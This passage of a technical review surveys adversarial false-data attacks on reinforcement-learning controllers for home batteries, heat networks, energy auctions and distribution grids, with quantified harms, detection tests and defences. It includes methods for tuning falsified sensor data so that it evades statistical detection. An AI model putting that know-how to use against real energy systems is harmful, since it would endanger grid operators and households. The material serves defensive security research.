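The attack more than tripled the house's electricity imports. Broda-Milian and colleagues describe this as more than tripling power consumption, but the house sent much of the extra energy back to the grid. The cost would depend on the tariff. For a house that would import 4,000 kWh a year without a battery, at an assumed $0.30 per kWh, moving the index from 0.88 to 3.27 adds 9,560 kWh of imports, or about $2,870 a year if exports earn nothing. If exports earned the full import price, the owner would lose only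 the value of the conversion losses. The ceiling for each reversed cycle, about twice the battery's capacity times the price difference, also assumes equal buying and selling prices, so it does not hold where exports are unpaid.

The daily peak is less sensitive to this way of counting, because a battery that charges at high power while the household is using electricity adds to the load on the connection. The average daily peak nearly tripled. The battery would also wear out faster, although none of the indices includes wear. Switching between charging and discharging every hour amounts to twelve cycles a day. If they were all full cycles, a battery with a life of 5,000 cycles would last less than 14 months.

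The false data needed for this attack were easy to spot. In a typical hour, the most heavily altered input moved by 0.29 of its normalised range, and in the worst hour by 0.8. Temperature readings were off by several degrees at every step. Broda-Milian tried to shrink the distortions by tuning the attack and targeting less-trained agents. Attacking an agent trained for 50 episodes instead of 500 took about two thirds as much distortion, which was still obvious. Even steering a half-trained agent towards a better policy required conspicuous changes. Small perturbations could shift the agent to almost any nearby action, but could not make it take whatever action the attacker chose.

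### Why reversing the battery does more harm

A simpler attack, between nudging the agent and dictating its exact action, aims to make it discharge when it would charge and charge when it would discharge. The amount it charges or discharges doesn't matter. The researchers call their version the bifurcation method because it divides the agent's possible actions into charging and discharging and pushes the agent from one group to the other.

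For example, a house might have 3 kWh of surplus solar energy at noon and need 3 kWh in the evening. If the agent stores the surplus and releases it in the evening, the house imports nothing. If false data make the agent store and release only 2.5 kWh, the house imports 0.5 kWh. If the false data reverse both decisions, the battery empties into the grid at noon and recharges in the evening. The house then imports 3 kWh for its own use and 3 kWh for the battery, twice what it would import without a battery.

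The experiments fit this account. The researchers attacked both agents with projected gradient descent at ε = 0.05, once directly and once to try to reverse the battery's action.

| Agent and attack | Decisions reversed | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, direct | 27% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Soft actor-critic, reversal | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
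| PPO with 20 levels, direct | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| PPO with 20 levels, reversal | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |

On true data the two agents performed almost equally well. If the soft actor-critic agent also started from about 0.88, the direct attack worsened its result by 0.14 and the reversal attack by 0.36. The average change in its action, on a scale from −1 to 1, grew proportionally much less, from 0.58 under the direct attack to 0.96 under the reversal attack, so the direction of the error clearly mattered as well as its size.

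The number of decisions an attack reverses is also not enough to measure its harm. When Broda-Milian repeated the reversal attack with the auto-conjugate gradient method, the attack reversed 92% of the soft actor-critic agent's decisions but did less harm, because many of the resulting orders were close to zero and barely moved the battery.

Reversal also keeps the agent's daily pattern of long charging and discharging periods, only at the wrong times, which helps explain why its effect stayed so far below the 3.27 of the targeted attack. Broda-Milian tested a variant that made the battery switch direction every hour. It did more damage than plain reversal to the soft actor-critic agent but needed a larger budget. Against the PPO agent, it succeeded in only 36% of hours and did less damage than plain reversal.

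CityLearn had scaled solar output incorrectly, so its highest recorded value was 0.004 instead of 1. At ε = 0.05, the attack could therefore shift solar output by up to 44 kWh in one hour, about twelve times the most the panels ever produced. It could also alter the time-of-day input. The index of 1.24 therefore measures how sensitive the network is, and a control system with even basic range checks would reject some of the inputs that produced it.

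### What remains when the inputs must look plausible

Broda-Milian and colleagues then restricted the reversal attack to make its data believable. They left the time and solar output untouched, reduced the budget for net consumption to match its faulty scaling, and kept every value within its normal range. They set ε to 0.03 for everything else, which allowed changes of up to 0.8 °C in temperature, 3 percentage points in the state of charge, 0.2 kWh in hourly load and one cent per kWh in price. By itself, keeping values within their normal range reduced the adversarial regret by more than a third.

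They tested this restricted attack on three agents, adding a PPO agent with continuous actions to separate the effect of the action space from that of the learning algorithm.

| Agent | Rise in consumption index | Rise in daily peaks | Rise in ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with 20 levels | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO with continuous actions | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

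The attack raised grid imports by nearly 10% for the soft actor-critic agent and about 3% for the discrete agent with 20 levels. Assuming that all three agents started from about 0.88, it cancelled roughly 70% to 85% of the continuous agents' savings and a fifth of the discrete agent's. None of them imported more than the house would have without a battery. In the hypothetical house that imports 4,000 kWh at $0.30 per kWh, the attack would cost the owner about $100 a year with a soft actor-critic agent and about $30 with a discrete one.

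The rise of 0.273 in the soft actor-critic agent's daily peaks is harder to interpret. According to the thesis, daily peaks under this attack were below the no-battery level, which could be true only if this agent's peaks were much lower than the discrete agent's before the attack.

Discrete actions seem to be a defence with little downside, since the agent with 20 action levels lost almost no performance on true data. However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the continuous PPO agent needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to reach a similar score. The advantage of discrete actions also does not extend to ramping, where all three agents lost about the same amount.

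The reason for the advantage is also unknown. The untargeted attacks moved the discrete agent from one level to another in 99% of hours, so resistance to small disturbances cannot be the whole explanation. The agent did resist jumps to the opposite side of zero, and the restricted attack changed its action in only 39% of hours.

### What statistical tests detected and missed

Broda-Milian and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how much two sets of data differ, to judge whether a defender could notice the false data. They compared a year of false observations with the true observations for the same year. The test did not detect the restricted attack, whose data differed from the true data no more than two samples of true data differ from each other.

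Even establishing that baseline was difficult. When the researchers compared consecutive months, weeks or days of true data, or even and odd hours, the test often produced a significant result even though there was no attack. The two samples matched only when the researchers randomly assigned 12 hours of every day to each. A real defender could not divide the data this way, because nobody has the true readings for the period under attack. Comparing this month's readings with last month's would produce false alarms whenever the weather changed.

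The same statistical test worked better when the researchers applied it to the changes from one hour to the next, separating false data from true with practical certainty. Gradient attacks compute each false observation separately, so the errors jump around. Temperature in the false data, for example, changed about 1.5 times as much from hour to hour as in the true data. But 97.6% of the individual changes were within the natural range. The test could recognise an attack from the pattern accumulated over a year, and the researchers did not try to identify single false readings. An attack lasting only one evening might end before the test could detect it.

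Some simpler checks are possible because the agent's inputs overlap. The agent reads a temperature forecast and, some hours later, the actual temperature, so an attack that distorts them independently makes the forecasts look less accurate. Broda-Milian found that the average error of the temperature forecasts rose by 0.75 °C. That increase is too small to raise suspicion, but the false data also contained small spikes of sunlight at night, which are easy to flag.

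### Attacks without access to the network

These attacks all require the agent's weights, except for a black-box version that uses a substitute network, trained in this case on one year of records. The black-box version takes a single gradient step. Iterated attacks worked less well in this setting because they exploit fine details of the substitute that the real agent does not share.

The attack cancelled all of the soft actor-critic agent's savings at ε ≈ 0.06 and all of the continuous PPO agent's at about 0.05. The agent with 20 levels lost all of its savings only at about 0.13, which corresponds to errors of 13 percentage points in the state of charge, 3.5 °C in temperature and 4 cents per kWh in price. At ε = 0.05 it lost only 0.03. The researchers found that attacks above ε = 0.03 were statistically detectable in this environment, so a black-box attacker would have to accept either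 a detectable attack or a small effect.

Random noise of up to 0.2 had no significant effect on consumption, and it needed nearly ten times the budget of the black-box attack to change as many actions. The agent could therefore tolerate bad sensors but still be vulnerable to much smaller errors chosen by an attacker.

### What adversarial training gained and cost

Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried to harden the PPO agent by alternately training it and an adversary, a second learning agent that distorts its inputs. The adversary had a large budget, 0.32 for the state of charge and 0.52 for the price. With a still larger budget, the PPO agent learned never to use the battery, a policy that false readings cannot make worse but that leaves the battery useless.

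With the smaller budget, the training almost eliminated the effect of a learned adversary that the agent had not met before, and it reduced the regret under every other attack. On true data, however, the hardened agent did worse than the ordinary agent on electricity consumption, cost, peaks and ramping. It did better on the last three measures under attack. Untargeted attacks also increased its electricity consumption by less, but it still imported more energy than the ordinary agent because its consumption was higher to begin with. The researchers do not recommend the method as a general defence against white-box attacks in CityLearn.

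The case for hardening the agent is stronger against black-box attacks, which are easier to carry out. When the attacker tried to reverse the battery's operation, consumption rose less than half as much with the hardened agent as with the ordinary one.

Broda-Milian found that the training made the hardened agent rely more on the time of day, which the adversary could not alter, and less on the state of charge and the household load. The untargeted attack still changed 99% of its actions, and the restricted attack changed 45%, up from 39% before the training. The hardened agent was about as easy to disturb as the ordinary one, but the disturbances did less harm. A soft actor-critic agent, which needed protection more, could not complete the training because its learning collapsed as the adversary improved.

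This trade-off is not universal. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), adversarial training improved an agent's performance even without an attack. The agent operated a simulated transmission grid while an adversary disconnected lines. Lines also fail for ordinary reasons, so this training prepares an agent for real conditions. A battery agent trained on false charge readings instead learns to rely less on a sensor that is normally right.

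### Other studies of demand response

Research on these attacks began a few years earlier. In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed was the first attack on a learning agent for demand response (adjusting electricity use to the needs of the grid). They treated the choice of false data as an integer optimisation problem and solved it with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move through the search space, each drawn towards the best found so far. The search needs no gradients, and it identified the data points where the agent was most vulnerable, which can help a defender with a limited budget choose which sensors to secure.

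In a 2022 *Applied Energy* paper, Zeng, Qiu and Sun extended the problem to several buildings. According to Broda-Milian and colleagues, the study used CityLearn and MARLISA, an algorithm that gives each building its own agent, and used the same alternating training to defend the agents against a learned adversary. Each MARLISA agent also predicts its building's consumption and passes the estimate to the next agent. Broda-Milian points out in the thesis that an attacker could falsify these messages as well as the sensor readings, so a false value in one building might influence decisions in others, an effect the single-house experiments could not test.

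An attack during training can reduce battery use without feeding the batteries false data. Gunn et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing*, studied an agent that sets energy prices for a group of microgrids and learns from their data. Falsifying the data from a small fraction of the microgrid controllers slowed the agent's learning considerably, and larger changes made it operate at a loss. The microgrid owners paid more for energy and had higher peak demand. They also used their batteries less because the poor prices gave them less reason to. Gunn et al. reduced the damage by removing from the training data the episodes that most influenced the agent's updates.

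### What a simulator without a network cannot show

CityLearn simulates a grid with unlimited capacity, so a building's imports never overheat cables, lower the voltage or cause outages. Prices come from historical records and do not respond to demand. The simulator also enforces the battery's limits, so commands to charge a full battery or discharge an empty one have no effect. The original version, introduced in *CityLearn* (2020), overrides the controller when necessary so that buildings always get the heating and cooling they need. An attack in this environment can therefore raise imports, costs and peaks, but it cannot cause a physical violation.

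Broda-Milian and colleagues describe their attacks as a way to alter load on the grid. They cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could cause cascading failures by acting at the right time. That attacker controlled large numbers of appliances directly, whereas an attacker using false data would have to mislead many battery agents in the same hour. The house-level results also don't show how the combined load would affect a particular network. Timing made no difference in CityLearn, but it could matter on a real network, which is close to its limits at certain hours.

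Broda-Milian expects changed actions to affect consumption more directly for water heaters, air conditioners and other loads that are either on or off, because any change to an on/off decision reverses it completely.

Studies that model the electricity network can also measure unserved load, a harm for which CityLearn has no index. *Securing demand–response in smart grids* simulates false prices on a standard 34-node test network and finds that up to 1.96% of the load could go unserved. Its defence reduced that share by 50% to 70%. Because the attack targeted pricing rather than a learned battery scheduler, the 1.96% figure cannot be applied directly to the CityLearn house.

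More recent work has moved in this direction. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and colleagues study agents that dispatch a distribution network and must account for the effect on voltage. Dagdougui, who co-wrote the CityLearn study, has turned to grid frequency control. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) examine how small errors in the observations affect a group of learned frequency controllers and propose a retraining phase as a defence. Frequency control works on a scale of seconds, so a wrong action leaves much less time for correction than a badly timed hour of battery charging.

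## Simulated attacks scored in profit: multi-energy systems and electricity markets

Researchers who study larger energy systems usually measure an attack by the money the operator loses. A figure in yuan or euros is easier to interpret than CityLearn's import index, but it depends on what the researchers counted as a cost. Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They simulated an operator that sells electricity, gas and heat, and found that a false indoor temperature cut its daily profit by 5% to 12%.

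### How a false temperature reaches the agent

The system links electricity, heat and gas. A small gas turbine turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and 50% into heat. An electric boiler converts electricity into heat, and a power-to-gas unit converts electricity into gas. The system also has a wind turbine, a 200 kWh battery and a 180 kWh heat store. The agent runs the conversion equipment and sets retail prices, but it does not directly control the battery or the heat store.

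The attacker multiplies the indoor temperature by a factor that starts at 1 and slowly grows:

false temperature = [1 + λ(1 − e^(−a(t − t₀)))] × true temperature

Here t₀ is the time the attack begins, λ sets its final size and a sets its speed. With invented values of λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5 per hour, a true temperature of 21 °C reads as 21.8 °C after one hour and 22.8 °C after four, then levels off at 23.1 °C, a drift too slow for a check for sudden jumps to detect.

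The scheduling software responds to a warmer reading by scheduling more heating, whereas an ordinary thermostat would heat less. The software calculates demand as the heat a building needs to stay at the reported temperature, which in steady conditions is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 0 °C outside, a false rise from 21 °C to 23.1 °C adds 10% to the calculated demand, and if it is 10 °C outside it adds 19%.

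The attack corrupts only one of the agent's nine inputs. Temperature is not an input, so the false reading affects the agent only through the heat demand. The attack follows a fixed formula that requires no knowledge of the agent's network. That makes it easier to carry out than the gradient attacks on CityLearn, but a more capable attacker could probably do more damage.

Under attack, an ordinary soft actor-critic agent ran the electric boiler much harder and the gas turbine less. The operator therefore used electricity to make unneeded heat while generating less electricity of its own.

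### What the attack cost

Li and colleagues repeated the test with and without the heat store, and with and without demand response, in which customers shift their electricity and gas use or accept less heat when the agent changes prices. They also trained a hardened agent. The table gives the operator's net profit for one day.

| Set-up | Ordinary agent, true data | Ordinary agent, attacked | Loss | Hardened agent, true data | Hardened agent, attacked | Loss |
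|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat store and demand response | ¥8,746 | ¥8,147 | 6.8% | ¥8,983 | ¥8,935 | 0.5% |
| Heat store only | ¥7,912 | ¥7,512 | 5.1% | ¥7,934 | ¥7,933 | 0.01% |
| Demand response only | ¥7,742 | ¥6,797 | 12.2% | ¥8,443 | ¥8,437 | 0.07% |
| Neither | ¥7,068 | ¥6,351 | 10.1% | ¥7,378 | ¥7,378 | under 0.01% |

The heat store reduced the ordinary agent's loss by ¥346 with demand response and by ¥316 without it. Surplus heat can go into the store and replace some of the heat the system would otherwise have to make later, so the mistake is partly reversible.

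Demand response raised the operator's profit in every case, including under attack, but it also increased the profit lost to the attack by about ¥200 with the heat store and ¥230 without it. A likely reason is that the agent sets retail prices from the same false heat demand, so the error affects customers as well as equipment.

### How much of the hardened agent's advantage is resistance

Training teaches the hardened agent to react less to changes in its inputs. For each training state, the method computes upper and lower limits on the orders the network could give if every input moved by up to ε. The simpler of its two techniques passes a range through each layer in place of a single number. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. These ranges widen from layer to layer and can become much wider than the true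 range of outputs, so the method combines them with a slower technique that gives tighter limits. Training then penalises the squared distance between the upper and lower limits. The agent trained normally for 500 episodes, then with a growing ε for 300 and with the full ε for the last 200.

Li and colleagues summarise the result as a 10% improvement in economic performance under attack. This figure matches the set-up with both the heat store and demand response, where the hardened agent earned ¥788 (9.7%) more than the ordinary one under attack. In the other three set-ups, the improvement ranged from 5.6% to 24.1%.

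However, the hardened agent also earned ¥236 more when there was no attack. This 30% of the ¥788 has nothing to do with resisting false data, and only the remaining ¥551 comes from a smaller adversarial regret. With demand response but no heat store, the share unrelated to the attack rises to 43%.

Hardening usually reduces performance on true data, as it did in CityLearn, so a gain needs an explanation. Penalising abrupt reactions might have made learning more stable, or the ordinary agent might have come from a poor training run. The study reports one profit figure per case, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

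The hardened agent may lose only ¥0.10 when its heat-demand reading drifts because it hardly uses that reading. The researchers simulated a typical day, when the hour alone predicts much of the heat demand, and the agent also reads the hour. Ignoring the demand reading would then protect the agent from errors in it with little loss of profit, as long as the weather stays typical. A test on an unusually cold day would show how much profit the defence loses when the reading adds information beyond the hour.

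The researchers tested only this attack pattern. The training method allows for changes in any input, so the agent may also resist false prices or charge readings, but the profit table provides no evidence of that.

### How a penalty can hide missing heat

One of the penalties in the agent's reward is a charge for heat that the system fails to deliver or produces in excess. Li and colleagues state that the profits in their table also include potential penalties and losses under attack. A physical failure, like an expensive purchase, therefore appears as a lower profit.

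Suppose the penalty is ¥2 for each kilowatt-hour of heat that customers need and don't receive. A shortfall of 300 kWh, which leaves people in cold rooms, then lowers profit by ¥600. Buying 1,000 kWh of unnecessary electricity at ¥0.60 per kWh lowers profit by the same amount, but the only effect is a slightly larger bill for the operator. A reported loss of ¥599 could come from either kind of failure.

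In this experiment, surplus heat is a more likely problem than a shortage, because the attack exaggerated demand. An attacker who lowered the temperature reading would make the system underestimate demand and could leave buildings cold, but the researchers did not test this. Their model includes a comfort limit, with a stricter range by day than by night, but they did not report the hours outside that range or the amount of heat undelivered or wasted. Those figures would have shown whether the harm was purely economic.

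The simulated system is also connected to the main grid, with a limit of 1,000 kW, which makes a purely economic loss more likely. Physical effects are still possible, however. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of microgrid energy management, lists greater line losses and possible voltage instability among the effects of attacks on grid-connected microgrids.

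Measuring an attack only by its cost can understate its effect on voltage. In *A Cyber-Physical Simulation Framework for Resilient Microgrids*, Das and Mitra (2026) falsified load data on a simulated 33-point test network with solar panels and a 3 MWh battery, running each three-day scenario 100 times. Raising the probability of an attack from 10% to 20% increased the average cost by only 6.9%, from ₹105,687 to ₹112,941, but doubled the share of time steps with a voltage violation, from 4.3% to 8.7%.

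This result is better evidence for using separate measures than for estimating how dangerous a misled agent is. Simple rules control the battery, which charges when solar output exceeds load and discharges when it falls short. The model also replaces the load at the attacked points with the falsified value. If the voltage calculation uses that value too, some of the violations come from the changed demand and would occur whatever the battery did.

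### Operating costs in other recent simulations

Losses from ordinary forecast errors give a sense of scale for losses from attacks. In *Adaptive multi-agent reinforcement learning for dynamic pricing and distributed energy management*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained agents for virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators, batteries and flexible loads that operate as one. Without any attack, errors of 5%, 20% and 25% in the renewable forecast raised the agents' costs by 1.28%, 6.93% and 9.87% respectively. A forecast error five times as large therefore raised costs by nearly eight times as much.

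The ordinary agent's 6.8% loss under the temperature attack is a share of profit, whereas the nearly identical percentage for a 20% forecast error is a share of cost. If an operator has revenue of ¥30,000 and costs of ¥21,254, a loss of ¥599 is 6.8% of its ¥8,746 profit but only 2.8% of its costs. An operator with a thin margin could therefore lose all its profit to an attack that barely changed its costs.

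Larger cost increases appear in trading between microgrids. *An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks* (Devangi, Bansal and Singhal, 2026) simulates microgrids that repeatedly propose trades until the total bought equals the total sold. The attacker alters some microgrids' proposals to raise their costs as much as possible. The false amounts add up to zero, so the market still appears to balance, and the attacker limits how fast they change so that they don't stand out.

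The study's defence gives less weight to trades that a detector flags as suspicious, and it reduced operating cost by about 18.4% compared with the undefended attack. The attack must therefore have raised costs by at least 22.6%, unless the defended market was cheaper to operate than the market before the attack. The result shows that false trading data can be expensive even when every participant responds to them correctly. It doesn't measure the weaknesses of a neural network, because these microgrids calculate their trades by optimisation.

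The extra cost in that study is also a waste of resources. Devangi and colleagues count generator costs and battery wear but not payments between microgrids, so no other participant receives what the attacked microgrids lose. In most markets, other participants gain some of what one loses, which can give an attacker a reason to act.

### Attacks with no obvious winner

The temperature attack would cost the operator about ¥72,000 over a 120-day heating season if every day matched the test day, but this money would be spent on unnecessary energy and would not go directly to the attacker. A company that sells energy to the operator might benefit, but an outsider would have a reason to attack only if they planned to demand a ransom or wanted to do harm.

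The poisoning attack on a price-setting agent in Gunn et al. (2022) is similar because it hurt both the operator and the microgrid owners. An owner who falsified their own controller's data would probably have paid more for energy too. Those who could gain are outside the group, such as a rival operator or the supplier that sells the group the rest of its energy.

Poisoning also gives the attacker little control over when the harm occurs. An attacker who wants to profit from a high price on a particular evening needs to know that the price will be high then, and a poisoned agent may not raise it at that time. Timing matters less for sabotage, and the damage can continue after the attacker stops supplying false data, until the operator retrains the agent.

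### A bidder who misstates demand

In an auction, a participant can supply false data by submitting a misleading bid. *Offense and defence against adversarial sample* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the heat network study, simulates an auction in which electric vehicles with spare energy sell to vehicles that need it. Each learned bidder reads its own demand or supply, the total demand, the total supply and whether it took part in the previous auction. It then chooses one of ten prices and one of ten quantities.

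The attacker is one of the bidders. By misstating its own demand, it changes the total demand that the other buyers see, which may lead them to bid worse. The researchers computed the false values with a version of the fast gradient sign method that changes only the inputs the attacker can influence. They also ran the attack among sellers, with the attacker misstating its supply.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the buyers' average cost rose at all, or if the sellers' average profit fell at all. Attacks against buyers succeeded in 32% to 52% of cases, and larger falsifications did not make success more likely. These rates are weak evidence of harm, because random variation alone could raise the average cost in about half of all trials. The evidence is better for sellers, because with 20 sellers the success rate rose from 45% for the smallest falsification to 69% for the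 largest. The researchers also report that average costs rose and average profits fell, most noticeably in small markets, where one bidder makes up more of the total.

The buyers' "cost" is also partly a penalty. A winning buyer pays its price times its quantity, but a losing buyer is scored as if it had paid twice that amount, although it has paid nothing and its car has received no energy. A rise in average cost can therefore mean more expensive electricity or more uncharged cars.

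The scoring may reward buying very little. A buyer that always offered the lowest price for the smallest quantity would score between 3 and 6 over the ten auctions of a round, depending on how many it won. The trained buyers averaged between 4.9 and 6.6, compared with about 30 for buyers that bid at random. Training may have taught them to bid well, or mainly to ask for little energy. To settle this, the study would need to report how much energy the cars received.

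The experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues shows that a participant could disturb its competitors without breaking into any system. They did not measure whether the attacker made money, so it is unclear whether a participant would want to do this. The attacker might get cheaper energy if its rivals bid less, but it might also have to pay for energy it only pretended to need.

As a defence, the researchers trained a second network to recognise false inputs and remove them before the auction. In their detailed results, the network generally caught more than 80% of the false inputs to buyers and more than 60% of those to sellers, although their abstract describes the protection as complete.

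### Households that gain by understating their charge

Home batteries provide the clearest case of an attacker who benefits. *False Data Injection Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Based Charging Coordination in Smart Grids* (Elshazly, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2024) simulates ten Australian households that share a limited amount of charging power. A learned coordinator sets how much power each battery receives, based on the state of charge its household reports. The coordinator's reward favours low total power use, equal charge levels and customer satisfaction, so a battery reported as empty gets priority.

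A household can exploit this by understating its charge. The researchers tested five ways to understate it, with two or four of the ten households cheating. Without cheating, the average charge was 28% when power was scarce and 57% when it was more plentiful.

| Available power and attack | Honest households' average charge | Cheating households' average charge | Rise in power use |
|---|---|---|---|
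| Scarce, all readings understated by a constant factor | 26% | 32% | 7.6% |
| Scarce, readings understated at peak times only | 18% | 42% | 15.5% |
| Plentiful, all readings understated by a constant factor | 55% | 60% | 5.0% |
| Plentiful, readings understated at peak times only | 47% | 69% | 13.0% |

The cheating households gained up to 14 percentage points of charge, and the honest ones lost up to 10. A household only has to tamper with its own meter, which is on its property, and needs no knowledge of the coordinator's network. The coordinator isn't malfunctioning, because its designers wanted it to send power to the emptiest battery.

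Two results are puzzling. The most damaging attack understated the charge by only 10% to 30%, and only at busy times, while the least damaging one understated it by 30% to 90% all day. Timing could explain some of this, but the researchers did not test it separately from the size of the falsification. It is also unclear where the extra power went. The coordinator used 15.5% more, but if four of ten households cheat and average a 42% charge while the other six average 18%, the overall average is 27.6%, almost the same as before. Every test shows redistribution from honest to cheating households, but the exact amounts are less certain.

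The study doesn't report electricity bills, so the measured gain is a fuller battery, not necessarily free energy. For a 10 kWh battery, 14 percentage points is 1.4 kWh, worth about €0.42 at €0.30 per kWh. That is hardly enough to justify tampering with a meter, though the extra charge would be worth more to a household that relies on its battery during power cuts.

Elshazly and colleagues also trained a detector that examines a day of reports from each household. It was 98.3% accurate on the five attacks it was trained on, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. At that rate, an honest household would trigger an alarm about eight times a year. After an alarm, the proposed system stops charging the household's battery until an inspector visits. If cheating is rare, the defence could therefore deprive honest customers of power more often than the cheats do.

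### A utility that sets the price

A seller of electricity can profit more directly by manipulating prices. *VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets* (Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates local markets of 20 and 100 households in which learned agents decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The utility trains a generative network on past prices so that its manipulated prices look realistic. The utility aims to charge households more when they buy and pay them less when they sell, although one passage of the paper gives the opposite directions. Households lost money in both markets, especially those that could not generate electricity.

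This differs from sending an agent a false price, because households trade with the utility at the manipulated price. If a household must buy 10 kWh and the utility raises the price from €0.30 to €0.33 per kWh, the household pays €0.30 more, however good its agent is. If the utility only displayed the false price and billed the true one, a household without a battery or flexible appliances would buy the same energy at the same cost. The heavier losses among households without generation therefore seem to result more from market power than from a weakness in their agents.

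Batteries could offer little protection in this model. They lose 30% of the energy when charging and another 30% when discharging, so storing energy pays only if the later price is more than twice the earlier one. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the utility knows every household's demand, generation and storage policy. A real utility might know demand from its meters, but it would need much more access to know each household's generation and storage policy.

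### What a profit motive changes

Research on wholesale markets treats profit as the attacker's main motive. *Energy Market Manipulation via False-Data Injection Attacks* (2025) reviews attacks on locational marginal prices, which reflect the cost of delivering electricity at each point in a network. An attacker who falsifies the measurements used to calculate these prices can raise or lower the prices at chosen points and profit by trading there. The review finds that researchers have studied the operational effects of such attacks more than their financial impact.

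An attacker seeking profit also has a reason to avoid physical damage. *Data-driven detection of financially motivated cyber attacks in the energy market* (Alsharif, 2026) contrasts attacks that disrupt operations with price manipulation that shifts money while keeping the data statistically normal. A blackout would attract investigators and might suspend trading, while a small distortion can earn money every day until someone notices. A saboteur may need to succeed only once and has less reason to keep the effects small.

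However, misleading dispatch agents is an indirect way to move a wholesale price. Making 1,000 home batteries discharge 5 kW each at the wrong time would add 5 MW to the supply, a tiny amount in a national market. If that lowered the price by €0.10 per MWh, a trader buying 500 MWh in that hour would save €50. The same 5 MW could move the price much further in a small local market, but there would be fewer trades to profit from and fewer suspects.

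## Simulated attacks on agents that dispatch a distribution network

An attack that made batteries inject five megawatts would hardly change a national electricity price, but it could push the voltage on a single local line past its limit. A simulation can show this only if it includes the distribution network, the medium- and low-voltage lines that carry electricity from a substation to its customers. In April 2025, Su Yi of Xiangtan University presented results from such a simulation, in which an attack with a budget of 0.05 raised the highest voltage in the network from 4.4% to 11.8% above its nominal value. Whether an overvoltage of that size would be dangerous depends on how long it lasts and which devices react to it.

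### What a power-flow model adds

Engineers usually express voltages per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 per unit on a 20 kV line is 21 kV. Dispatch studies commonly require the voltage at every node, a point where lines, loads or generators connect, to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. Lines and transformers also have current limits, because current heats them.

A power-flow model calculates the voltages and currents that follow from a given set of loads and orders. At every node i, the solution must satisfy

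Pᵢ = Vᵢ × Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Pᵢ is the net power fed in at the node, V and θ are the sizes and phase angles of the voltages, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Because the voltages multiply one another, software solves the equations by successive approximation.

For a single line, a simpler formula comes close:

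voltage change ≈ (R × P + X × Q) / V²

R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and P and Q are the real and reactive power it carries. When Q is zero, the line loses about R × P² / V², so doubling P doubles the change in voltage but quadruples the loss.

Suppose a 20 kV line has a resistance of 4 ohms and a voltage of 1.02 per unit at the substation. At noon, the far end has 3 MW of solar output, 1 MW of load, and a battery that can charge or discharge at 2 MW. If the battery charges at 2 MW, no power flows along the line and the far-end voltage stays at 1.02. If false data make the battery discharge at 2 MW instead, 4 MW flows back towards the substation, the far-end voltage rises to 1.06, and the line loses 160 kW. CityLearn's consumption index would not reflect this mistake in the hour it happened, because the site imports no power in either case.

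### A budget of 5% and a voltage of 1.118

Su co-wrote a 2026 paper with Dai and colleagues on several agents that dispatch a distribution network together. The figures from Su's talk compare the same agents with and without an attack at ε = 0.05.

| Measure | True data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest voltage (per unit) | 0.952 | 0.936 |
| Highest voltage (per unit) | 1.044 | 1.118 |
| Energy lost in the network | 1.39 MWh | 1.98 MWh |
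| Summed objective (lower is better) | 10.88 | 16.98 |

On true data, the agents kept the voltage at every node between 0.95 and 1.05. The attack pushed the highest voltage 0.068 above that range and the lowest 0.014 below it, so the overvoltage was about five times the undervoltage. That pattern would fit orders that left too much generation, or too little consumption, in part of the network.

A single node in a single time step can set the highest or lowest voltage, so these figures don't show how many customers an attack would affect or for how long. The losses, which rose by 42%, are a better guide because they add up over the whole test. If every flow had grown by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.19, the square root of 1.42. A line loaded to 80% of its limit would then reach 95%, and one loaded to 90% would reach 107%. The increases were probably uneven, with some lines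 hardly affected and others much more heavily loaded.

At €100 per MWh, the extra 0.59 MWh of losses costs only €59. The summed objective rose by 56%, more than the losses did, so losses alone can't account for the increase. Evaluating this attack in euros would leave out the overvoltage, its most serious effect.

### Why the state of charge hardly mattered

Su also separated the effect by sensor type. False wind, solar and load readings caused the damage, while false readings of the batteries' state of charge had almost no effect. This seems surprising, because in the earlier calculations a false charge reading could leave a site without expected energy.

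One explanation is that losses and voltages depend on the power flowing at each moment, so an agent whose task is to keep them low mainly needs the present load and generation. In the line example, the best order at noon is to charge at 2 MW whether the battery is 30% or 60% full. The state of charge matters near the ends of its range, or when the agent has to save energy for a later price peak. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can rarely make a half-full battery look full or empty.

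The simulator may also have made charge readings less important, if it enforces the battery's limits from the true charge as CityLearn does. The number of sensors could matter too, since an attacker who falsifies thirty load readings can do more than one who falsifies three charge readings, even if the agent is equally sensitive to each. Only the first of these explanations would justify less protection for charge readings, and experiments that falsify battery measurements directly are a better test of it.

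### Why coordinated errors do more than noise

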